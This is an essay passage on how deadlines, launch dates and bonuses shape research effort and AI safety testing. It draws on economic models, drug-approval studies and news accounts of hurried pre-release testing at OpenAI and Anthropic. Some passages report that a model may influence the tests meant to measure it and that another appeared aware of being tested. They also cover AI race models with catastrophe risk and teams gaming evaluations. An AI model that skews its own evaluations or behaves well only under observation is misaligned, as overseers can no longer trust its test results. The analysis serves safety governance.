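This rule comes from *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016). It implies that a better researcher should sometimes give up sooner. In this example, someone who would solve a solvable problem 60% of the time should stop after two failed quarters, because failure by a very able researcher is stronger evidence that the problem has no solution.

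Pessimism also raises the bonus needed to make the work worthwhile for the less able researcher. If the first quarter were the only chance, $600,000 would be enough, but by the third quarter it takes about $912,000. A researcher who can see the larger bonus coming has a reason to put off working until then, so the company must raise the early bonuses too. If nobody discounts the future, it offers $912,000 throughout. Halac and colleagues find that with discounting, the best bonus for the less able researcher rises until the end date if the abler researcher should persist longer.

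An end date helps because it stops people from working on a hopeless problem, but the company will often set it too early. When the company can observe neither effort nor ability, it has to pay able researchers extra so that they don't take the contract meant for less able ones. Ending the less able researchers' projects early reduces that extra pay. Halac and colleagues show that the company no longer sets the end date too early if it can observe either effort or ability.

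Funding can also end too early when the company watches closely. In *The Financing of Innovation*, Bergemann and Hege (2005) compared funders who can see how a researcher uses the money with funders who cannot. Both stopped funding sooner than was efficient. The funder who could see also released money more and more slowly, because it could not commit to a fixed period of support. They found that both sides could be better off with the less informed funder, whose contract works as a commitment to fund the project for a limited time. A guaranteed budget until a known date might similarly help a long alignment project more than a review every few weeks.

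People who are unsure whether a project is possible still rush before the deadline, but their effort may slump first. In Külpmann's examples with two impatient teammates and a 5% chance that the project is impossible, effort declines as failures accumulate and then climbs as the deadline approaches.

### Teammates who wait for each other

If two researchers work on the three-month problem and each receives $100,000 when either succeeds, each has a reason to let the other do the work. In the model, each starts with an effort of 0.2, so together they do less at first than one researcher alone, who starts at 0.5. Their chance of success within a month is 38%, compared with 44% for the single researcher. They catch up only near the deadline, by which time their chance of success is 95%, compared with 94%, and the company pays two bonuses if they succeed.

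*Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) describes the same problem among teammates who cannot see each other's effort and do not know whether the project will succeed. They work less and postpone more, and larger teams take longer to succeed. Their effort declines over time but never stops. They do not rush at the end, which Külpmann attributes to Bonatti and Hörner's assumption that each extra unit of effort is as burdensome as the one before, so cramming adds no extra burden.

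Deadlines help in this setting because they limit how long anyone can wait for a colleague. In the two-person example, cutting the deadline from twelve weeks to six raises the chance of success in the first month from 38% to 65% but lowers the overall chance from 95% to 90%. In Bonatti and Hörner's model, better monitoring does not necessarily help.

A deadline can be too short, however, when several successes are more useful than one. *Delay and Deadlines* by Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014) models two partners who can each hide a success. They work little when the deadline is far off, but announce a success immediately. When the deadline is close, they work hard, and a partner who has succeeded hides it so that the other will keep working. The project then continues until the deadline even if the partners finished the useful work long before.

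The best deadline in this model is long enough for useful work but short enough to limit such waiting. Secrecy also has a benefit, since a partner who does not know the other has succeeded works harder. But Campbell and colleagues assume that delay harms only the partners. If two testers are examining an AI model that other staff already use internally, and one holds back a finding, those staff could remain exposed to a known flaw.

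### Work in stages

In many safety checks, more than one step has to succeed. A team may first have to find a way to elicit a dangerous ability from a model and then measure how well existing safeguards contain it. Managers can see the final measurement, but they may have to take the team's word that the first step worked.

With one final deadline, a researcher who is still on the first step will eventually give up. Suppose a job needs two breakthroughs, and steady work brings one a month on average. The chance of getting both is 26% with a month left and under 3% with a week left. The chance falls faster than the time remaining, so at some point doing something else becomes more attractive. Green and Taylor describe such an agent as one who will "run out of steam". As the deadline approaches, researchers who are behind therefore reduce their effort, while those who are nearly done increase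 it.

If missing an early deadline for the first step means dismissal, a researcher with nothing to show will claim success. Green and Taylor therefore propose a soft deadline. Until that date, the company does not ask about progress and pays according to when the whole project is finished. At the soft deadline, it asks whether the first step is complete. A researcher who says yes gets a short, firm deadline for the rest, while one who says no goes on probation, during which the company may end the project at any moment, with the same probability each day. A researcher who completes the first step during probation reports it and then gets the short, firm deadline.

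The company gets researchers to tell the truth about whether they have a result by setting the risk of termination so that probation lasts, on average, exactly as long as the firm deadline. Someone without a result can expect the same amount of time either way, so they gain nothing by lying. Someone with a result prefers a guaranteed period in which to finish over the risk of termination. Because probation has no fixed end, a researcher who is behind does not reach a point at which trying is plainly useless.

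No employer is likely to dismiss people by lottery, and Green and Taylor knew of no funder that announces random deadlines. They do compare such deadlines to the vague warnings of the US National Institutes of Health, which tell grant holders that they "risk losing funding" if a progress report is very late. Their model also supports longer deadlines where skilled people are scarce and money is plentiful. As experts gain bargaining power, the only change to the best contract is a later soft deadline, and more projects succeed. Safety researchers at leading AI developers are in roughly that position, although they may use their bargaining power to ask for higher pay instead of more time.

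A milestone can be useful without a bonus of its own. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* explains that venture capital investors use milestones to learn cheaply whether a start-up deserves more money. It also notes that models of staged work by a single agent generally put all the pay at the end. An AI developer could likewise use an early evaluation to decide whether to continue a line of safety research, without paying anyone for the evaluation's result.

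This assumes that researchers believe the deadline. Sponsors often extend deadlines when a project suffers a late setback, because by then little work seems to remain. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues find that the best response to such a setback is to choose at random between cancelling the project and extending it. A sponsor who cannot commit to that grants more time. In the earlier example, a researcher who expects a three-month deadline to slip to six months starts with an effort of 0.29 instead of 0.5, so expecting an extension makes the project more likely to need one.

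### When the researcher knows how much work remains

A company may not know how long a project should take, and the expert best placed to judge may want to prolong the job. *Designing Deadlines* (Madsen, 2022) studies a firm in this position. The best contract combines a deadline with incentive payments that shrink as the deadline approaches. An expert who admits early that the work is finished gives up the remaining months of employment, and the larger early payment compensates for that.

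If the firm can also learn from the project's output, the deadline should start out strict and loosen as performance declines. A deadline helps whether or not the firm can learn this way, because without one the expert could always ask for more time.

These shrinking payments are the reverse of Halac and colleagues' rising ones. Which is better depends on whether the company is more worried about researchers giving up on a hard problem or prolonging an easy one. Madsen's model leaves out a third problem that can arise in safety checks before a release. A tester with a launch bonus would rather finish early, and might say the work is complete when it is not. Larger payments for early completion would then make this problem worse.

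### Procrastination

The examples so far assume that people plan consistently, but many people give extra weight to today. Suppose a task would cost a researcher the equivalent of $20,000 in effort, each month of delay would add $5,000, and the bonus arrives at the end of the year either way. A consistent planner does the task now. A researcher who gives everything after today a weight of 0.7 compares $20,000 now with 0.7 × $25,000, or $17,500, next month, and postpones. The comparison is the same next month, so they postpone again. They would start only if each month of delay added more than about $8,600.

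A company could impose such a penalty immediately, but waiting to do a task is sometimes sensible, for instance when a better tool is about to arrive. In *Incentives for Procrastinators*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) analysed tasks that are more burdensome at some times than at others. If only the worker knows how burdensome the task is at a given time, an employer can still get consistent planners to do it at the right moment, but often cannot get procrastinators to do so. The best available scheme for procrastinators typically punishes delay more heavily as time passes. A deadline is a crude version of this scheme, with no penalty for delay before the date and a large one after it.

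Not every experiment supports deadlines for procrastinators. Harvard Business Review's *To keep people from procrastinating, don't give them a deadline* (2022) describes one in which Maroš Servátka and three other researchers invited 3,276 people to complete a short online survey in return for a $10 donation to charity. Some had a week, some a month and some no deadline. Those without a deadline returned the most surveys and responded fastest. Perhaps a deadline suggested that the task could wait. But the survey took little time and nobody's pay depended on it, so the result is more relevant to optional requests, such as reviewing a colleague's test, than to a bonus worth months of salary.

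### Evidence from sales and government spending

Salespeople often earn a bonus for reaching a target within the financial year. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, looked for the effect of these deadlines in manufacturers' sales. Companies end their financial years in different months, so the effect of a company's deadline can be separated from seasonal changes in sales. Sales were higher at the end of the financial year than in the middle, and lower at the beginning.

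The dip in sales after the deadline suggests that salespeople moved sales earlier, although a last-minute rush could also explain the rise before it. They can do this by offering discounts or persuading customers to buy in December instead of January, without increasing total sales. A safety team could similarly finish easy tests before a deadline and postpone difficult ones, so a burst of completed work at the end of a quarter would not show that the team had worked harder.

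US government spending is a sharper example. Federal agencies generally lose money they have not spent by the end of the financial year. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that procurement spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. According to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), 8.7% of the year's spending fell in the last week, compared with 1.9% if spending were even, and 16.5% fell in the last month.

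Quality also fell at the end of the year. In an earlier version of their paper, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) reported that information technology projects from that period were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to score below the central quality rating. The one agency that could carry unspent technology money into the next year had neither a year-end spike in that spending nor a drop in quality. This comparison is persuasive because it shows what happens without the deadline, although a single agency may differ from the others for other reasons. Liebman and Mahoney estimated that letting agencies keep unspent money could bring welfare gains of up to 13%.

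Neither study tests the effort formula directly. In the three-month example, effort rises only among researchers who have not yet succeeded, and their number keeps falling. Each researcher has a 44% chance of finishing in the first month, 31% in the second and 19% in the third, so a company with a hundred such projects would see fewer completions as the deadline approached. Salespeople and procurement officers, by contrast, can keep making separate deals until the last day. Testing the formula would require records of individual projects, including when people worked on each and when it succeeded.

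No leading AI developer publishes such records for its safety staff, so it isn't known whether their work bunches before bonus dates or launches. The federal study may apply most closely to computing power. If a safety team loses its unused computing time at the end of each quarter, it has a reason to run whatever experiments are ready, just as a federal agency has a reason to spend a budget that is about to expire. A developer could easily test this by letting the team carry unused time over and seeing whether the rush disappears.

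## What fixed launch dates do to safety checks

A launch date can cut safety checks short even when nobody's pay depends on it. It applies to a product, unlike a bonus deadline, which applies to a researcher's pay.

Suppose a developer plans to finish training a model six weeks before launch and use that time for safety checks. If training runs five weeks late and the launch date stays the same, the testers have one week. Because testing comes last, any earlier delay shortens it. If the model has a serious flaw and each week of testing has a 30% chance of finding it, testers would find it 88% of the time in six weeks but only 30% of the time in one. They may work harder as the date approaches, as the deadline model predicts, but even at double their usual pace they would find the flaw only 51% of the time.

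A short testing period also changes which tests a team runs. A standard set of questions about dangerous chemistry can run overnight. But it can take weeks to train a special version of the model on biological data to learn what a determined misuser could get out of it, so a team in a hurry is likely to skip that test. And if testers find a flaw on the last day, the company has no time to fix it and test again, so it must either move the date or release a model it knows is flawed.

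### Where launch dates come from

Competition is one reason for early launch dates. People who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025 said OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this pressure as a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, describes the model's assumptions. Firms see enormous value in being first, but unsafe AGI could cause a catastrophe that harms all of them, whoever built it. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety,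 which lowers the risk but slows the firm down. When more firms split the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, leaving a smaller fraction for safety.

A simpler calculation with the same ingredients shows why. Let being first be worth 100 to the winner if all goes well, and let a catastrophe cost every firm 100. All firms are the same size, and a firm's chance of winning is its share of everything the industry spends on speed. The chance that the winner's AGI causes a catastrophe equals the share of its own resources that the winner spent on speed. If each of N firms chooses the best split for itself, that share is

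(N − 1) / (3N − 1)

| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Expected value for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 |

The more rivals a firm has, the larger its proportional gain from speed. Doubling its speed raises a firm's chance of winning from 50% to 67% if it has one rival, an increase of a third. If it has nine rivals, its chance rises from 10% to 18%, an increase of four-fifths.

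With five firms, each would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a firm that left the race would lower its expected value from −14 to −27, because it would give up its chance of winning and still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find a critical number of firms above which all of them keep racing towards an outcome with a negative expected value. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk depends on whether the industry is above or below that number. With few firms, they can make the race safer.

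An ordinary product launch is less of a winner-takes-all contest, since a company can still sell a model that arrives a month after a rival's. But launches are frequent, and each week of testing before one slows the company down.

Economists disagree about whether one company's caution would slow the others. In the Chicago model, competitors should slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to a safer pace. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that they slow only part of the way. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, show that the answer can depend on how quickly firms see each other stop. In their model, each of two firms would rather stop once the risk is high enough, provided the other stops too. Both stop if each can see immediately when the other does, but they may race until disaster if they find out slowly. Outsiders can see a launch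 but not most of the testing before it, so a rival who notices a late launch cannot easily tell whether careful testing or trouble in training delayed it.

Gan also models whether developers can make up for lost time by devoting more computing power to safety research. The model follows three labs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance would fall to 54%. A shared rule that stretched the period to 69 months would cut it to 4%. Extra time has such a large effect because Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and that labs learn as much in a month early in the period as in a month late in it. The figures describe a scenario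 and are not forecasts, but they give a reason to doubt that more computing power for safety can fully replace a later date.

### Testing times at OpenAI and Anthropic

The Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, described the rush before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI had recently adopted a protocol for testing new models for catastrophic risks, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply it. Company leaders had already set a May launch date. Three people familiar with the matter said that some safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet that date, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and the testers fitted the evaluations into one week despite complaints from staff.

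OpenAI's account partly matches theirs. A representative of the team that ran the tests said a week was enough to complete them, but called the timing "squeezed". The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with executives that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features to continue safety work, and would allow more time in future.

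The fallback plan would have let OpenAI act on a failed test and still keep its launch date, but it gave nobody more time to find a problem. The team had to warn the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises leaders, that there would be little time to analyse them. None of the people quoted described a danger that the tests had missed, and many employees had expected the model to pass.

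In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some of those involved said the testing had become less thorough. OpenAI had promised to test whether its models could be misused, for example to help develop biological weapons. Such tests can require custom data and extra training of the model, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model that engineers continue to change.

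Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. In the system card, the report published with o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI stated that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and concluded that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any of the three risk categories the company tracks.

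The independent evaluator METR also tested both models before their release, but said it did so in "a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as expecting the models to perform better if testers put more effort into drawing out their abilities. Even with this limited testing, *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* gave o3 a time horizon of about an hour and a half, compared with 54 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes about half the time.

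METR's caveat points to a bias as well as a loss of precision. Testers look for a dangerous ability by trying to bring it out, so when they have little time, they are more likely to miss an ability the model has than to report one it lacks. Hurried capability tests therefore tend to make a model look safer than it is.

The drop from six months to a few days probably overstates the change. GPT-4's testers had to develop methods that later teams could reuse, and the six months may include time when engineers were still adjusting the model.

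In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model itself to fix its evaluation software and analyse results "under time pressure". Anthropic noted the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it. The outside evaluator Apollo Research received an early version in late January, less than two weeks before the release. The model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo judged that useful conclusions would take much more time and gave no formal assessment.

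System cards rarely list how many days each test took, so these cases cannot establish a trend. None of the accounts links the schedule to anyone's bonus.

### Drug reviews before a deadline

Drug regulation offers larger samples and a record of later outcomes. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and in return promised to decide on 90% of new applications by a deadline. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two colleagues reported that drugs approved close to the deadline were more likely to prove unsafe, as measured by withdrawals from the market and new "black box" warnings, which mark severe risks on a drug's label.

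The FDA objected that it could not reproduce the study's numbers. Its deputy director Douglas Throckmorton said that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said that the FDA's records lacked others. The original study had found safety problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the rest. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few missing warnings could noticeably change them.

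Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with data over a longer period. They first showed that deadlines affect when the FDA decides. For urgent drugs, which have a six-month deadline, the chance of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such peak before 1992. For other drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month under the original deadline and shifted to the tenth when the deadline moved to ten months, which is hard to explain by anything but the deadline.

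Carpenter and colleagues then looked at safety in 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, after adjusting for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. The researchers suggest that deadlines do the most harm to the final stage of review, when the agency settles the label and the plan for managing risks. They also note that a missed deadline is obvious and quickly punished, while the consequences of a poor decision are uncertain and slow to appear. A manager at an AI developer is in much the same position when choosing between a late launch and an inadequate safety check.

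The main weakness is that the FDA does not choose at random which drugs to approve near the deadline. Drugs with ambiguous evidence may take longest to review, and they might cause more safety problems later whatever the schedule. Adjusting for a drug's novelty and the disease it treats reduces this problem but does not remove it. Two studies co-written by the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli also question whether the link between approvals near the deadline and safety is robust.

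Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, cite both of these challenges and examine a different kind of deadline. They know of no regulator in their study with a formal year-end target. Yet December accounts for 15% of US approvals and 21% of those in a sample from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, compared with 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also jump in the week before Lunar New Year, but only in the Asian countries. Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators want to finish pending work before a new period begins.

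Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs, and the excess was larger when December was unusually busy. Drugs whose applications were due for a decision in December caused no more harm than others, which suggests that companies weren't timing risky applications to reach regulators during the rush. Regulators also don't seem to have left complex cases until last, since the drugs approved in December were no more novel than the rest.

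Reports of adverse effects are an imperfect measure, because someone has to file them and popular drugs attract more of them. The result held after adjusting for how widely Americans used each drug. In the main comparison, however, the European estimate is statistically significant by the usual standard, but the US estimate falls just short. The data also don't measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner.

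The December result may be more relevant to AI developers because no fees or bonuses depended on the date. If regulators hurry to finish their work before January, safety testers may well hurry when the whole company is waiting for a launch.

### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

A profit forecast can put a whole company under time pressure, since managers have until the end of the period to reach it. For *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel matched injury records from US workplaces with the profits of the companies that owned them. Injury and illness rates were roughly a tenth higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. The first group also had heavier workloads and unusually low discretionary spending, which managers can cut at short notice. The link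 with injuries was stronger where fewer workers belonged to unions.

Caskey and Ozel could not observe why managers acted as they did, and companies report their own injuries. The companies that beat their forecasts comfortably did not have the most injuries, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that a rush of orders both lifted profits and tired out workers. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its managers will face such forecasts too.

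### When tight deadlines reduce shortcuts

In Robert Austin's 2001 model of software developers, adding a little time to a schedule can backfire. The developers care about quality but fear for their careers if they miss a deadline. When they are running late, they can take a shortcut that nobody will notice for some time, such as skipping a check.

Shortcuts are most common when the deadline is moderately tight, because most people seem to finish on time and a late developer stands out. If the deadline is very loose, few developers run late and few need shortcuts. If it is very tight, almost everyone misses it, so a manager has little reason to blame any one person for being late, and developers can take the time to finish the job properly.

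Suppose testers who are running late will cut corners only if more than 30% of their colleagues meet the deadline. If only 20% can finish careful work in time, the others accept being late and nobody cuts corners. If the manager adds enough slack for 40% to finish, being late becomes embarrassing and the other 60% take shortcuts. The share taking shortcuts falls to 5% only when there is much more slack and 95% can finish.

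The tight deadline works only if testers expect one another to be late. If they all believe their colleagues will cut corners and finish, each has a reason to do the same. It also requires that late work still gets done. With a fixed launch date, the company releases the model whether or not the tests are complete, so an impossible schedule causes tests to be skipped rather than finished late. An AI developer could use Austin's argument for tight deadlines only if it also had a release gate, a rule that blocks the launch until the tests are complete.

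### What shorter testing proves

A company may need less time because it has become better at testing. Suppose a full set of checks takes twelve weeks, nine to run the tests and three for people to read the results and follow up anything strange. If automation makes the tests run ten times as fast, the same checks take less than four weeks. But if the company allows only one week, the tests take four and a half of the five working days, leaving people half a day for three weeks of work. OpenAI's point about automation could therefore justify a large cut in testing time, but not a cut to a few days. AI agents can do some of the reading too, but then the company depends on AI to judge AI, which is the risk Anthropic described.

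Monitoring after launch can replace some tests. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the company can notice and correct it within days. But it cannot take back instructions for making a pathogen once a user has copied them, or recall a model it has published for download. Monitoring customers also does not address harm that happens while staff use a model internally before launch. Longer testing would not solve everything, though. METR said of its work on o3 that pre-deployment capability testing "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

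When testers find serious problems would be better evidence than how long they test. If they stop finding problems well before the launch, a shorter testing period would probably have missed little. If they are still finding them in the last few days, the launch has probably cut the work short. A developer could also continue the same tests for a month after the launch and count the new problems found. Cohen and colleagues propose a stricter version for drugs, in which regulators would re-examine those approved in a year-end rush before allowing them onto the market.

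## Whether researchers look for and report problems before a launch

Even a team with plenty of time finds a problem only if someone looks for it, and the company learns of it only if that person reports it. A safety finding is usually bad news. It can delay a release that colleagues have worked on for months, and if pay depends on the release date, the delay can cost them and the finder money.

### What an honest report costs

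Suppose a tester finds a serious flaw shortly before launch and will receive a bonus B if the model goes out on time. Reporting the flaw delays the launch past the bonus date with probability d. If the tester keeps quiet, the company later discovers the silence with probability q and imposes a penalty K. On average, reporting costs the tester dB and silence costs qK. A tester who cares only about money will therefore report if the company offers a reward R that satisfies

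R ≥ dB − qK

If a tester would lose a $100,000 bonus when a launch is delayed, and reporting a problem has a 60% chance of delaying it, reporting costs the tester $60,000 on average. If staying silent carries a 5% chance of discovery and a $400,000 penalty, silence costs $20,000 on average. A reward for reporting would have to be at least $40,000 to make up the difference. Without a reward, the penalty would have to be at least $1.2 million, which is more than many testers could pay.

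The company can also make a delay less likely by having an earlier version ready to launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If this cut the chance of missing the bonus date from 60% to 20%, researchers would lose no more by reporting a problem than by staying silent, and the company would not need to offer a reward for reporting.

Colleagues' bonuses make testers less willing to report problems. If 20 colleagues have the same launch bonus as the tester, a report costs them a combined $1.2 million on average. A tester who counts each dollar their colleagues lose as five cents of their own would need another $60,000 to report, bringing the total reward to $100,000. Fear of dismissal, which can discourage any open disagreement, would raise the required reward further.

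But most people care about honesty as well as money. *Preferences for Truth-telling*, which combines data from 90 experiments, finds that people lie surprisingly little even when lying pays. They seem to want to be honest and to look honest. Many testers would therefore report a known flaw for less than the formula requires, or for nothing.

### Rewards for looking

A $40,000 reward gives the tester a reason to report a flaw but no reason to look for one. A tester who finds a flaw loses $20,000 on average, whether they stay silent or report it and collect the reward, while a tester who never looks loses nothing. A preference for honesty does not help much, because someone who hasn't looked has nothing to hide and does not have to lie.

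Suppose an extra week of testing costs the tester the equivalent of $2,000 in effort and has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw. To make the week worthwhile, the reward must cover the $60,000 expected loss from delay plus $20,000 for effort, because finding one flaw takes ten such weeks on average. The table shows how the required reward changes with the launch bonus.

| Tester's launch bonus | Reward needed to report a known flaw | Reward needed to look for one |
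|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| $50,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| None | None | $20,000 |

Taking testers off the launch bonus is therefore cheaper than paying them to act against it. The company could also penalise testers for flaws they should have found. If that penalty were as large and as likely as the one for silence, the top row's reward for looking would fall to $60,000. But proving that a tester should have found a flaw is harder than proving that they hid one.

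Large rewards also encourage false alarms. If the company paid $80,000 for every report, and a made-up problem had a 20% chance of delaying the launch, the tester would give up $20,000 in expected bonus to gain $80,000. The company could pay only for flaws it confirms. A false alarm would then be profitable only if it had more than a 25% chance of passing the check.

But paying only for confirmed flaws discourages testers from reporting problems they are unsure about. A tester who sees a 50% chance that a strange result is a real flaw can expect $40,000 from an $80,000 reward. If reporting is as likely to delay the launch as before, it still costs the tester $60,000, for a net loss of $20,000. Silence now costs only $10,000, so the tester says nothing. The reward would have to be $100,000 to change that. The company could instead reward any report that a competent reviewer judges worth investigating,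 whether or not the flaw turns out to be real.

### Warnings about one's own work

A warning is harder to get from someone whose own work is in trouble, such as a researcher who built a safeguard and begins to doubt it. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, model this situation with an agent who chooses how hard to work, privately learns how likely the project is to succeed, and then reports to the company, which may cancel the project. Under the best contract, the agent earns most after a success, less after a warning that leads to cancellation, and least after a failure that came without warning.

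Paying researchers for warnings weakens their incentive to work hard, because it reduces what they lose by coasting. Suppose a safeguard project can turn out to be hopeless (no chance of success), doubtful (a 40% chance) or promising (an 80% chance). Hard work costs the researcher $20,000 in effort and makes the project more likely to be promising.

| Prospects | Chance after hard work | Chance after coasting |
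|---|---|---|
| Hopeless | 20% | 50% |
| Doubtful | 30% | 30% |
| Promising | 50% | 20% |

If the company cancels only hopeless projects, a success bonus of about $83,000 is enough to make hard work worthwhile. The researcher loses nothing by admitting that a project is hopeless, so the company doesn't have to pay for the warning. The company pays about $43,000 on average.

If the company also wants to cancel doubtful projects, it must pay at least 40% of the success bonus for a warning, because the researcher could expect that much from keeping quiet. Researchers with hopeless projects will collect this payment too, so they lose less money by coasting, and the success bonus has to double to about $167,000. The payment for a warning is then $67,000, and the average cost to the company rises to $100,000.

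The company therefore saves about $57,000 in pay by letting doubtful projects run. Since 30% of projects are doubtful, this is worthwhile unless each doubtful project loses more than about $189,000. Levitt and Snyder find more generally that a company should commit to continuing some projects that it expects to lose money. If it cannot make that commitment, it may do better not to seek warnings at all, because with warnings it would cancel projects too readily, and that would make hard work too expensive to reward.

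That advice suits a company that bears all the losses from a failed project. A developer that ignores harm to outsiders will spend too little on warnings.

Levitt and Snyder also show that a warning costs the company nothing extra if the company can still see the project's outcome after responding. For example, a company could license a rival technology as insurance while continuing its own project. An AI developer could similarly delay the launch but still test the doubtful safeguard in a closed environment. The researcher's pay could then depend on the result, as it would have without the warning.

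Another solution is to ask someone who did not do the work. Levitt and Snyder point out that independent auditors are valuable because they have no reason to hide bad news. But an auditor who discovers their own earlier mistake has a reason to hide it. So does an evaluator who approved one AI model and then finds a flaw in the next that was probably in both. Levitt and Snyder support their theoretical model with anecdotes because they had no systematic data to test it.

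### Bonuses for low injury counts

Many employers pay a bonus when few injuries occur, and workers can earn it by working safely or by not reporting injuries. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. The refinery had tied bonuses to low rates of injury and illness, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions.

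The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, cites this case in *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012). Fear of reprisals could have kept the workers quiet even without bonuses, so the case doesn't prove that bonuses silence workers.

GAO found little research on whether incentive programmes affect reporting. Of the 26 workplace safety studies it reviewed, two tested this, and neither found an effect. Only one of the two concerned bonuses for low injury counts. That study asked nurses how often people reported injuries where they worked, so it measured their impressions rather than actual reports.

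Several of the more than 50 experts and officials GAO interviewed still believed that these bonuses could discourage reporting, especially of minor injuries that are easy to hide. They expected a stronger effect when a whole team loses its reward over one injury, because colleagues then pressure each other. A launch bonus shared by a whole team could create the same pressure. The effect is hard to measure because researchers rarely have access to the medical records they would need to count unreported injuries. Outsiders have the same difficulty with AI developers, which do not publish how many flaws their staff find or how many go unreported.

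The evidence on drug tests is more direct. A study of a large retail chain found signs that testing workers for drugs after an accident discouraged them from reporting minor injuries. GAO also found that how an employer manages safety affects reporting more than any single programme does. Three of the four studies on this question linked a good safety culture, including open discussion of hazards, to more reporting.

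Customers can also create pressure for low numbers. Among US manufacturers that did contract work, a GAO survey found that 38% of those whose potential clients had asked for their injury figures had bonuses for low injury rates, compared with 13% of the others. The requests may not be the cause, since large companies may be more likely both to receive them and to pay bonuses. But an AI developer whose customers ask how many safety problems a model has would have a similar reason to reward a low count.

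The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, instead suggests incentives for identifying hazards and for helping to investigate injuries and near misses, according to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012). One study in GAO's review compared both kinds of programme and found fewer injuries only where employers rewarded safe behaviour. The equivalent at an AI developer would be to reward testers for following up strange results rather than for having few open problems on launch day.

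### Evaluations that a team can pass without the intended work

A bonus for passing an evaluation can also reward a team for training its model on questions very similar to those in the test, or for running the test several times and reporting only the best result. The model would then pass without becoming any safer.

In *The importance of being honest*, Klein (2016) models a researcher who can idle, investigate an uncertain idea honestly or fake a success that the company cannot tell from a real one. If faking produces successes faster than honest work would even when the idea is right, no bonus can make the researcher work honestly. Otherwise, the company can get honest work by paying only for later successes. This works because a researcher who succeeds honestly learns that the idea is right and can expect to succeed again, while one who fakes a success learns nothing about the idea.

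A simplified version with a fixed number of tests shows the effect. Suppose a researcher thinks a new safeguard has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it has an 80% chance of passing each honest test. Otherwise it never passes one. A faked result has a 50% chance of passing each test.

| Passes required for the bonus | Chance with honest work | Chance with faking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% |
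| 2 | 32% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 6% |

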